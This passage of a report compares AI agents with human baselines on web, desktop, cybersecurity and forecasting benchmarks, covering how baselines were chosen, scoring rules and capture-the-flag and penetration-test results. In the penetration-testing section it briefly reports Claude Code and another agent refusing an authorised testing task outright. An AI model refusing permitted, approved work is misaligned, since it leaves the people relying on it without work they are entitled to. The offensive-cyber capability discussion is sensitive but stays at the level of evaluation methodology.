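The student failures that Zhou and colleagues describe were the students' own mistakes. WebArena does contain some deliberately impossible tasks, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done, but the students got every one of those right. The 78% human score therefore doesn't show that many of WebArena's tasks "cannot be performed," although *WebATLAS* (2025), a paper presenting a web agent, cites it as the reason for that claim.

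The benchmark did have faults, though. *WebArena Verified*, a later correction, audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and repaired graders that checked for the wrong thing. On the one baseline agent tested, the corrections reduced false negatives (correct work marked as a failure) by about 11%. Some of the original graders were also too lenient and accepted "N/A" for any impossible task, whatever the agent thought the obstacle was. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent now has to state what kind of operation it performed and can give a specific error, such as a missing item or a lack of permission.

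Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a 165-task subset of WebArena. They reviewed every run that the original grader had failed, checking the state of the website and the screenshots, and changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably done what the task required. In the best configuration, the grader had accepted 51 tasks and the reviewers accepted 63, which raised the score from 30.9% to 38.2%. Across the four configurations, the review raised scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Common grading errors were rejecting correct answers in the wrong format and missing changes to the website. The reviewers didn't look for failures among the runs that had passed, so the net error could be smaller.

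Gan and colleagues reviewed only agents' runs, but their results allow a rough bound on how much of the students' 22-point shortfall came from such faults. The grader had wrongly rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of GPT-5.5's correct runs. If it had rejected students' correct work at the lower rate, they would have solved about 93% of the tasks. At the higher rate, they would have solved 104%, which is impossible. So the grader must have wrongly rejected less than 24.6% of the students' correct work, perhaps because people tend to answer in a format that graders accept. Zhou and colleagues' review of the recordings provides a separate limit. If misreading and unfinished work account for half of the shortfall, at most about 11 points are left for faulty tasks, faulty grading and everything else.

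Benchmarks can also lose tasks after people have taken them. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a new interface for web agents, reports results on 789 of the 812 corrected tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need could no longer be downloaded. An agent tested today may therefore face a slightly different set of tasks from the one sampled for the students.

### Scores that the selection of questions produced

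People looking things up on the internet correctly answered 92% of GAIA's questions and 25% of BrowseComp's. Most of the difference comes from which questions each team kept.

GAIA's human score is a by-product of quality control. After one annotator wrote a question, two others answered it independently. A question counted as valid if both agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Only 68% of the drafts passed overall, and 47% at the hardest level. Mialon and colleagues corrected or removed the rest, then calculated the human score from the valid questions alone.

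Under that rule, at least one of the two annotators was right on every valid question, so the human score could not have been lower than 50%, however hard the questions were. A score of 92% means that one of the two annotators was wrong on 16% of the valid questions. At the hardest level, where the score was 87%, the figure was 26%. The rule sensibly removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes clear questions that were too difficult for both annotators. The result is closer to a measure of how often a careful person makes mistakes on questions that people can answer than to the share of GAIA an ordinary person could solve.

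BrowseComp's writers aimed for questions that another person couldn't answer within ten minutes, even with full access to the web. OpenAI then had trainers from the same pool as the writers attempt nearly all the questions without help from AI assistants. The trainers gave up on 71% of them. When they did give an answer, it matched the official one 86% of the time, so they got about 25% correct overall. OpenAI's Deep Research agent had already scored 51.5% when the benchmark came out, well above this human baseline. People get bored in a way that software doesn't, and the trainers' score depended heavily on how long they were willing to keep searching. The option to stop after two hours limited that time.

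### Where agents stand in 2026

When the other four benchmarks appeared, agents scored far below people. The best agents scored 14% on WebArena, 16% on VisualWebArena, 12% on OSWorld and 15% on GAIA. Those results are now out of date, and agents have clearly passed the students on OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed the top agent at 90.2% in early August and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

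Steel.dev's *WebArena* tracker listed a best score of 71.6% on the original WebArena in March 2026, still a little below the students' score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions in October 2025, but newer models probably score much higher.

The OSWorld result has attracted the strongest claims. gentic.news (2026) wrote in June that about ten models had cleared the "human-expert baseline" of 72.4%. That figure comes from students whom Xie and colleagues chose partly because they had never used the software, so calling it an expert baseline overstates what clearing it shows.

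Even the modest claim compares results obtained under different conditions. Epoch AI notes in its review of *OSWorld* that the maintainers update the benchmark continuously, so agents in 2026 aren't attempting quite the same tasks as the students did in 2024. XLANG Lab, whose *OSWorld* site still quotes the 72.36% figure, lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. The original agents had 15 steps per task, while Claude Fable 5 had 100 in its leaderboard entry. Epoch AI also found that success often depends on how an ambiguous instruction is interpreted. A student fails if their interpretation is reasonable but differs from the one used in grading, while developers who test agents on the same public benchmark for two years have plenty of time to learn which interpretation is accepted.

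Agents can also use methods that the students were unlikely to think of. Many OSWorld tasks don't require the graphical interface. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that had to trim a video using GIMP and instead did it with a command-line tool. They found that tasks such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds were easy for agents and hard for people. An agent's strengths can therefore differ from a person's, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee that it can do everything the students could.

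The OSWorld results still show that the best agents complete more of these short desktop tasks than computer science students did when they first used the software. The margin of 14 to 18 points is too large to be explained by sampling error in 369 tasks. It is much less clear whether the agents also beat people who know the software. If a tutorial had helped OSWorld's students as much as it helped the people in *VideoWebArena*, they would have scored between 83% and 88%, about level with Claude Fable 5. That is a guess, since the tasks and the people were different, but it suggests that giving the students very little training could remove much of the agents' lead.

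Harder successors to WebArena and OSWorld leave agents more room to improve. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, some involving audio and video, across 20 websites, and the best agent tested completed 62.3%. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, some 50 times the median for the original OSWorld. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 completing 44.3% of the tasks in full, as of August. The time skilled people take is a better guide to office work than newcomers' success rate, but it doesn't show how often skilled people would get every part of a task right.

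### Who should set the baseline

An office worker who does a task every day has advantages over a capable student that affect the score. The worker knows which menu the command is in and what a colleague means by a loosely worded request. They have usually made the common mistakes already and notice when a total looks wrong. Even among professional programmers, METR's contractors were far slower than the maintainers who knew the code. The worker's advantage may be mainly speed on easy tasks, where students already score around 85%, and accuracy on long ones.

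A person's skill can vary widely from one website to another. WebArena's graduate students had probably used GitLab or something like it, but few would have run an online store. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people from other backgrounds might perform differently, and that an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a shared codebase). They report human scores by type of task rather than by website, so readers can't check whether the students did better on the sites they knew.

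A better comparison group would match the tasks. Software developers would do the GitLab tasks, people who manage online stores would do the administration tasks, and members of the public would do the shopping. For OSWorld, researchers would need to recruit regular LibreOffice users or pay people to practice first, because most people who use spreadsheets at work use Excel and would be nearly as lost in LibreOffice on Ubuntu as the students were. Newcomers are still the right group for some claims, such as whether an agent would help somebody with a program they have never used, so it would be worth testing both groups and reporting their results separately. Familiarity could also matter for deceptive websites, since regular customers know what the normal checkout looks like.

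Researchers should set the test conditions as carefully as they recruit participants. They should pay participants more for correct work than for fast work, and tell them whether they may search the web or use the command line. Reviewers should check rejected attempts by both people and agents, as Gan and colleagues did for agents, and also check a sample of accepted attempts.

Testing experienced users on the older benchmarks would not take long. At an average of five minutes per task, one person could attempt all of OSWorld in about 31 hours, so ten experienced users could each do the full set in less total time than METR's baseliners spent on software tasks in 2025. OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks, and one pass through it would take a skilled person roughly 170 hours.

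## Cybersecurity tasks measured against competitors and hired testers

The people who set the web baselines were mostly new to the software. Researchers testing agents' hacking ability can draw on much more experienced people because computer security has a large competitive scene. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams race to find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately flawed program or system. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, and organizers often publish the time each team found it. Evaluators have taken human baselines from past contest records, entered agents in live contests, and hired professionals.

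### The fastest team's time

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from four contests aimed at professionals. They rated each task by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it in the contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Contests give extra points or prizes to the first team to solve a task, so competitors have a reason to hurry.

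The drawback is that the fastest time depends on how many people enter. Suppose the time one person needs to solve a task follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, and N people start at once. The chance that one of them is still working after time t is e^(−t/μ), so the chance that all of them are is

> P(nobody has solved it by time t) = (e^(−t/μ))^N = e^(−Nt/μ)

The fastest entrant's time also follows an exponential distribution, with mean μ/N. If people take 10 hours on average, the fastest of 100 entrants takes 6 minutes on average. The task is no easier, and a typical entrant still needs most of a day.

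The exponential distribution exaggerates the effect because it implies that a few lucky people finish almost instantly. With 4,000 entrants, the fastest would take 9 seconds on average, hardly enough time to read the task. METR found that its baseliners' times were closer to log-normal. With a log-normal distribution, the effect is smaller but still far too large to ignore. If the median person takes 10 hours and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3, roughly the spread between METR's baseliners, the fastest of 100 typically takes about 77 minutes and the fastest of 4,000 about 30 minutes.

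Cybench's four contests differ in size, and Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the times differently for each:

| Contest | Tasks in Cybench | Teams | Source of the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements |
| HKCert | 2 | More than 500 | Organizers' occasional messages |

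Hack The Box drew 5.4 times as many teams as Glacier. Assuming the extra teams were as good as the rest, a task first solved in 11 minutes at Hack The Box would have taken Glacier's fastest team about an hour if solve times are exponentially distributed, or 16 minutes if they are log-normal. The real correction is unknown because many registered teams never try and the strongest teams probably enter most of the big contests.

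Other features of the data inflate first solve times. The clock starts when the contest opens or the organizers release the challenge, even if no one is working on it yet. If a team spends its first six hours on other challenges, those hours count too. Teams also have several members, who may work on one challenge together or split up, so a first solve time doesn't measure any one person's working time.

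One of the HKCert times depends on a guess about when the challenge was released. Organizers announced its first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. They had released a second batch of challenges after four hours, and because this one was labeled "easy", Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to that batch and recorded 52 minutes. GPT-4o solved the task with step-by-step guidance, and it was the hardest task that any model solved in the main single-attempt runs, so the best model result could correspond to a human time of either 52 minutes or nearly five hours.

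First solve times are still useful for ranking tasks by difficulty. In 2024, models without guidance solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks at or below 11 minutes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of all 40 tasks with one attempt per task.

Those results are now out of date. By late 2025, the best score on Cybench's leaderboard was 55%, and newer models probably score far higher. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has its own suite of hacking tasks, six of which take experts an estimated eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the same model about seven months ahead of the previous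 trend across about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Agents and people in the same contest

In a live contest, agents and people attempt the same challenges over the same days, so nobody has to reconstruct the human times from old messages. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such events that the non-profit Palisade Research ran with the training platform Hack The Box in March 2025.

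The AI vs. Humans competition lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The fastest of these, CAI, finished 20th. Its developers had spent about 500 hours building its scaffold, while the developer of another of the four had spent 17 hours.

The organizers made this event easy for agents to enter by choosing challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. They set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half. A week later, several of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest whose 62 challenges were more varied. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. CAI solved 20 and came 859th. Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had come 21st in the first event,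 came 2,496th because its scaffold couldn't work with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

Petrov and Volkov give CAI's percentile both among all registered teams and among teams that solved at least one challenge. Extending this to the other agents shows how much the choice matters:

| Agent | Contest | Solved | Rank | Top share of registered teams | Top share of teams that solved anything |
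|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 20 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| CAI | Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 859 | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Cyber Apocalypse | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Cyber Apocalypse | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | 39.4% | 80.1% |

Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans at Cyber Apocalypse, but the comparison is with teams, which averaged 2.3 people. The figure also includes teams that solved nothing. These made up more than half of registered teams, and many of them may never have opened a challenge. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the best AI outperformed 78%. An agent that solved 2 of the 62 challenges did better than most registered teams but worse than four fifths of the teams that solved any.

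The best denominator would be the teams that attempted at least one challenge, since counting only teams that solved something leaves out people who tried hard and failed. The analysis of NeuroGrid, a later 72-hour contest on Hack The Box, uses this count. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 of the 1,337 registered human-only teams and 120 of the 156 registered AI teams attempted a challenge. AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate. However, people oversaw the AI teams, so the result compares people who used AI agents with people who were supposed to work without them.

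Ranks also depend on when they are measured. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's developers, reports that the agent was sixth overall after three hours of AI vs. Humans, when they paused it. Human teams kept working, and by the end of the contest it had dropped to 20th. Sixth place is fair evidence of the agent's speed, but the final rank is more a measure of what people can do in a weekend, and it also reflects the developers' decision to stop.

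Anthropic enters Claude in public competitions partly because they attract a mix of high school teams, students and professional researchers. A single percentile combines these groups. Ranking an agent separately against each group would be more informative, but organizers would need to collect entrants' backgrounds.

### Ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested professional penetration testers and AI agents on a working network rather than on contest challenges, which are self-contained puzzles with a known answer. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The target was a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and everyone started with a student-level account.

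The researchers recruited through word of mouth, professional organizations and online security communities, then chose ten people based on their reported qualifications. Several had found serious flaws in widely used software. Each received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours within four days of access. A flat fee avoids METR's problem of paying people to abandon hard tasks, but it gives testers no financial reason to keep looking once they have a respectable result.

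Each valid finding earned points for severity (1 for informational, 2 for low, 3 for medium, 5 for high and 8 for critical) and for technical complexity:

> total score = Σ (complexity + severity)

Complexity is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it, each rated out of ten. If the tester confirmed the flaw but didn't exploit it, the formula subtracts a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. A high-severity flaw rated 4 for both detection and exploitation scores 13 points if exploited and 8.2 if only confirmed.

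ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, has a supervisor that delegates work to several sub-agents at once. They ran it in two configurations, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other a mixture of models, and counted only the first ten hours of each run. A selection of the results:

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person P1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
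| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person P2 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person P4 | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Person P7 (lowest-scoring person) | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 19.4 |

Claude Code and another agent refused the task outright, and a third found nothing.

ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals under the study's scoring formula, but its exact rank depends on the scoring rules. The formula does not penalize invalid reports, though a client would have to spend time checking them. Deducting three points for each one, the value of a medium severity rating, would put P2 ahead of ARTEMIS. P4 found more valid flaws than ARTEMIS and earned the most severity points, but lost complexity points because P4 confirmed most of those flaws without exploiting them. If such findings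 earned full credit, the published ratings would give P4 153 points, P1 139 and ARTEMIS 112. ARTEMIS stays in the top three under all these rules, so the claim that it performed like a strong participant is more robust than the claim that it came second.

The researchers also gave people and agents different instructions. They told people to work as they normally would, judge what was worth their time and focus on what would give a client the best value. They told the agents to find, exploit and log every vulnerability they could. A score that adds up findings rewards the second approach. Lin and colleagues also designed a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold after studying how P2 had worked. If they ranked that version, its design drew on the work of one of the people it was competing against.

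Lin and colleagues' abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost exactly the professional rate, which comes from an average US salary. The study's own participants received about $200 an hour for ten hours' work. The agent figures cover only model usage and leave out the cost of the researchers who watched every session in case something went wrong.

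### What ten people can support

Ten participants is a small sample for judging how an agent compares with professional testers in general. If they were a random sample of similar testers, beating nine of them would give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to almost 100% for the share of such testers the agent would beat. The GPT-5 version beat five, which gives an interval of 19% to 81%. The better version's result is decent evidence that it beats the median tester of this kind, but can't show that it is in the top 10%.

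Even those intervals are too narrow, because the participants weren't a random sample and each version of ARTEMIS appears to have run only once. Lin and colleagues say the sample was too small for proper hypothesis testing. The test was also shorter than the one to two weeks a penetration test usually lasts, and the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

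All ten human testers found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them system or administrator access. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, most of which only one or two people found. Organizations that hire a single tester should therefore expect to miss many flaws, and an agent can be useful if it finds different flaws, even if it finds fewer. The agent missed a serious flaw that 80% of the people found, because it struggled with a graphical interface, but it broke into an older server that no person exploited.

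An attacker may need only one serious flaw. Both versions of ARTEMIS and all ten professionals found at least one, so the difference between second and seventh place disappears on that measure. Total score measures a tester's value to a client well, but it may not measure how dangerous an attacker would be.

### Timing professionals

Several researchers have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, and their choice of human times has strongly affected the results. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about one hour from Cyber Apocalypse data, using models from a few months earlier. They used the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag, which includes any breaks and presumably leaves out people who never solved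 it.

Peters had relied heavily on Cybench's first solve times, both directly and as a guide for estimating other tasks. When a commenter pointed out that these times come from the fastest group, Peters agreed that this could explain much of why the horizon was so short. The two estimates also used different tasks and agents, but relying on the winners' times would still shorten the horizon, since a typical person takes much longer. Peters later added, in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), that many of the human times were AI-assisted estimates and that all the longer tasks came from contests.

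Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, then recruited professionals to better measure how long tasks take people. Its notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* (2026), offered paid short-term work on tasks matched to each person's skills. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours. Time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, according to the report as quoted in Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026).

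Petrov and Volkov's one-hour horizon would have grown to almost four hours by February 2026 at the faster rate, which is close to the new result. Peters's 6-minute horizon would have grown to about 16 minutes. The agreement between median contestants and professionals could be a coincidence, but the fastest teams' times look like the outlier.

Ten people would each have to attempt 29 tasks to give every task even one human time. Many of the ratings must therefore come from one person or from some other source, which makes individual task lengths uncertain. Horizons also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) the agent can use. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit was ten million tokens instead of two million, even though the human times were the same. A horizon therefore means little without a stated token limit.

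AISI uses a stricter 80% success threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human times for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its November estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the task suite could barely measure the two models. Without the token limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

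AISI also tests agents on simulated networks, where attacks require many steps. It estimated that one 32-step attack on a corporate network would take a human expert 14 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by August, AISI's estimate for a 32-step corporate attack was roughly 20 hours. If both estimates are for the same network, the estimate rose by more than 40% for an unchanged task. Timing a handful of experts on the attack would establish how long it takes more convincingly than another estimate would.

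### Contest skill and professional skill

Security work is divided into specialties, so one person can be an expert and a near-beginner in the same evaluation. Lin and colleagues' ten professionals rated themselves from 0 to 10, averaging 7.4 for attacking websites, 4.9 for reverse engineering and 4.2 for cryptography. Sixteen of Cybench's 40 tasks are cryptography and only eight are web security. AI vs. Humans had only cryptography and reverse engineering tasks. These professionals might have placed quite low in that contest, but that would be little evidence of how well they do their jobs.

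Matching people to tasks, as Lyptus did, solves part of this problem. The baseline then reflects a specialist's performance on each task, and no single employee could match it across the whole set. This is reasonable for a claim about a well-staffed team, but it sets too high a standard for a claim about one professional.

Strong competitors have skills that ordinary professionals may lack. When Petrov and Volkov asked the leading human teams how they had kept up with the agents, the players credited years of competition experience and familiarity with the standard techniques. A tester on a real network has to decide where to look, notice which of thousands of machines are worth attention and avoid breaking anything, whereas contest organizers do most of that work for competitors by choosing the challenge.

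Results suggest that agents with similar scores on contest tasks can differ widely on work closer to professional testing. On Cybench, a contest benchmark, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent scaffold, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same two combinations scored 53.2 and 19.4. That gap is hard to dismiss, though each combination was run on the network only once.

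Contest baselines are further complicated when entrants may use AI, because a high rank no longer shows that somebody is a good hacker without it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person contest in which participants could use an AI assistant. People with little contest experience but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while people with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few challenges.

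### Choosing the reference attacker

AI developers set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards to a model, and a human baseline can help them decide whether the model has reached one. The right baseline depends on which kind of attacker the threshold is about. AISI makes this distinction by grading its tasks from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little security knowledge, up to "expert".

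If the concern is that AI will turn novices into capable attackers, evaluators need to know whether novices with an agent can do things that previously required training. Showing that the agent beats a novice isn't enough, because novices can do so little on their own that a harmless agent could beat them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* provides evidence of what novices can do with AI. Novices and more technical users were given eight hours and chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025, and both groups still found the harder contest challenges very difficult. RAND reports that users without security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with agents. The baseline here is the novices' earlier performance, and a professional's ability is the level novices might reach.

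If the concern is the number of attacks, professionals are the natural comparison. An agent that only equals an average tester can still work around the clock and on many targets at once, even though it doesn't add a new kind of attack. Cost and speed then matter as much as skill, so the $18 version of ARTEMIS is more relevant than its seventh place suggests. Evaluators also need to ask who benefits, because comparing an agent only with experts could miss its main effect. *Model Evaluation*, the security company Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, concludes that the model helps moderately skilled operators most and gives highly skilled ones focused support on narrow subtasks.

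Some thresholds concern attacks that few people can carry out today. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* summarizes OpenAI's "High" level as the point at which a model can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. For exploit development, the median contestant is far too weak a baseline, and so are most penetration testers. The fastest team's time is more appropriate because the threshold concerns what the best attackers can do. Evaluators should still use these times only to compare agents with top teams, not as estimates of the hours an ordinary expert would need.

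The same agent could therefore pass a threshold based on novices, look about average against professionals and fall well short of the best teams. Reporting all three results would be better than choosing one, but evaluators using thresholds still have to decide when to act. If the harm would be severe and they are unsure which attacker to worry about, it seems safer to act on the lowest threshold the agent has clearly passed, even though some safeguards will come too early.

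A contest baseline can't establish whether a model would help any of these attackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls strong contest performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help in real attacks. It is clearly not sufficient, because contest challenges have no defenders trying to stop the attacker. But it may not be necessary either, since an agent can fail simply because its scaffold can't connect to other machines.

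Real attackers also have more time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites investigations in which intruders detected in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days. A patient group can wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts. The professionals on the university network had about ten hours, and the longest task in AISI's time-horizon suite takes an expert 12 hours. Neither baseline measures what a skilled team could do in two weeks against defenders trying to keep it out.

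## Forecasting questions measured against the public, experts and crowds

Software, web and hacking tasks have answers before anyone attempts them, so an agent may do well because it saw the answer in training. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. For example, people and agents can predict in the same week whether inflation will exceed 3% next month, and their accuracy can be compared once the figure is published.

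The main drawback of testing agents on future events is the wait for results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this kind of test ideal but warns that it can take months or longer. Some researchers instead test agents on past events and try to block information from after the question date. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes one such paper in which an agent slightly outscored superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The paper reports that later information had leaked into 1.65% of the search results. An agent can use many results for each question, so the share of affected questions may be higher. The review concluded that nobody claiming parity with superforecasters had yet ruled out leaks or chance.

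*AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that if nobody collects good human forecasts when a benchmark is created, they are impossible to obtain later.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster gives a probability f between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error:

> Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. A benchmark averages the scores over many questions.

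The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports f, their expected score is

> p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever they report, and the first is zero only when f equals p. A person who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

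Many scoring rules that look reasonable don't have this property. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the example of scoring a forecast by its distance from the outcome. Under that rule, the same person expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so exaggerating lowers their expected error.

### The two ForecastBench panels

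*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that generates new questions automatically. Market questions, such as whether a politician in a G20 country will blame a deepfake for losing an election, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dataset questions, such as whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%, come from regularly updated records. For each dataset question, forecasters give separate probabilities for several dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

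In July 2024, two groups of people answered questions from a set of 200:

| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and Facebook ads | Strong record on geopolitical questions |
| Pay | $5 plus bonuses for an introductory survey, $10 for the main survey | At least $1,000, plus bonuses for individual accuracy |
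| Time | One hour | Nine days |
| Questions each | 20 | At least 20 |
| Discussion | None | From about halfway through |
| Forecasts per question | 49 on average | 8 on average |
| Brier score of the group's median | 0.121 | 0.096 |

The members of the public had about three minutes per question, including time to write down their reasoning, so their score reflects quick judgments. They weren't a representative sample of any country. About 31% lived in South Africa and 15% in the United States, and three quarters were under 35.

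With eight forecasts on each of 200 questions, superforecasters averaged about 41 each, twice what the study required. They could choose the extra questions and may have favored subjects they knew. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters did not work in teams. This is only partly right, because in the second stage participants could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question.

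Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best AI score, 0.122, with a prompt that included the market's latest estimate for each market question. The best AI score without those estimates was 0.136. The human participants also saw the estimates, so 0.122 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

The 95% intervals for the superforecasters' score (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude's (0.099 to 0.146) overlap, but the difference between the scores was highly significant (p < 0.001). This is possible because both answered the same questions. A surprising event worsens both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does.

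Half of the questions that Karger and colleagues gave the models asked about pairs of events, for example the chance that both would happen. To save the experts' time, the researchers left these questions out of the human surveys. They calculated the published human scores for them by multiplying people's probabilities for the separate events. Multiplying gives the wrong answer when the events are related, which puts people at a disadvantage, but the superforecasters still did better than the best model, scoring 0.076 against 0.130.

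### Comparing 2024 forecasts with 2026 agents

The superforecasters' score still comes from July 2024, while agents have answered new questions every two weeks since then. Comparing raw Brier scores would be unfair because some sets of questions are easier than others. *An IRT forecasting model* makes the general point that an average Brier score depends partly on which events a forecaster predicted.

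*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains the correction. ForecastBench adjusts a forecaster's Brier score on each market question by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on questions where the market scores 0.12, and an agent later scores 0.07 on questions where the market scores 0.08. The agent has the better raw score, but the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the market by 0.02, while the agent beat it by only 0.01. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the actual superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173.

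Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. The estimate excludes models once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The 2024 superforecasters can therefore be compared with a 2026 agent only through a chain of models that answered overlapping sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that each layer of this statistical bridging adds uncertainty.

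The adjustment could also go wrong in other ways:

- It assumes that beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found that it is easier on questions the market finds hard. Correcting for this moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the problem is real but happens not to matter here.
- Market prices may have improved since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI. Beating the market would then be harder for today's agents than it was for the superforecasters.
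- Developers have had two years to study the templates for dataset questions, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

In March 2026, the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so that higher is better and always answering 0.5 earns 50. Readers can compare index values from the same day, but not from different months. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed, because the benchmark's whole pool of market questions had become harder. The benchmark adds the pool's average difficulty back to the score before converting it to the index.

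Kučinskas and colleagues first described the Brier Index as proper, like the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published a correction after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The rankings are unaffected because the benchmark averages Brier scores before converting them.

### Standings in 2026

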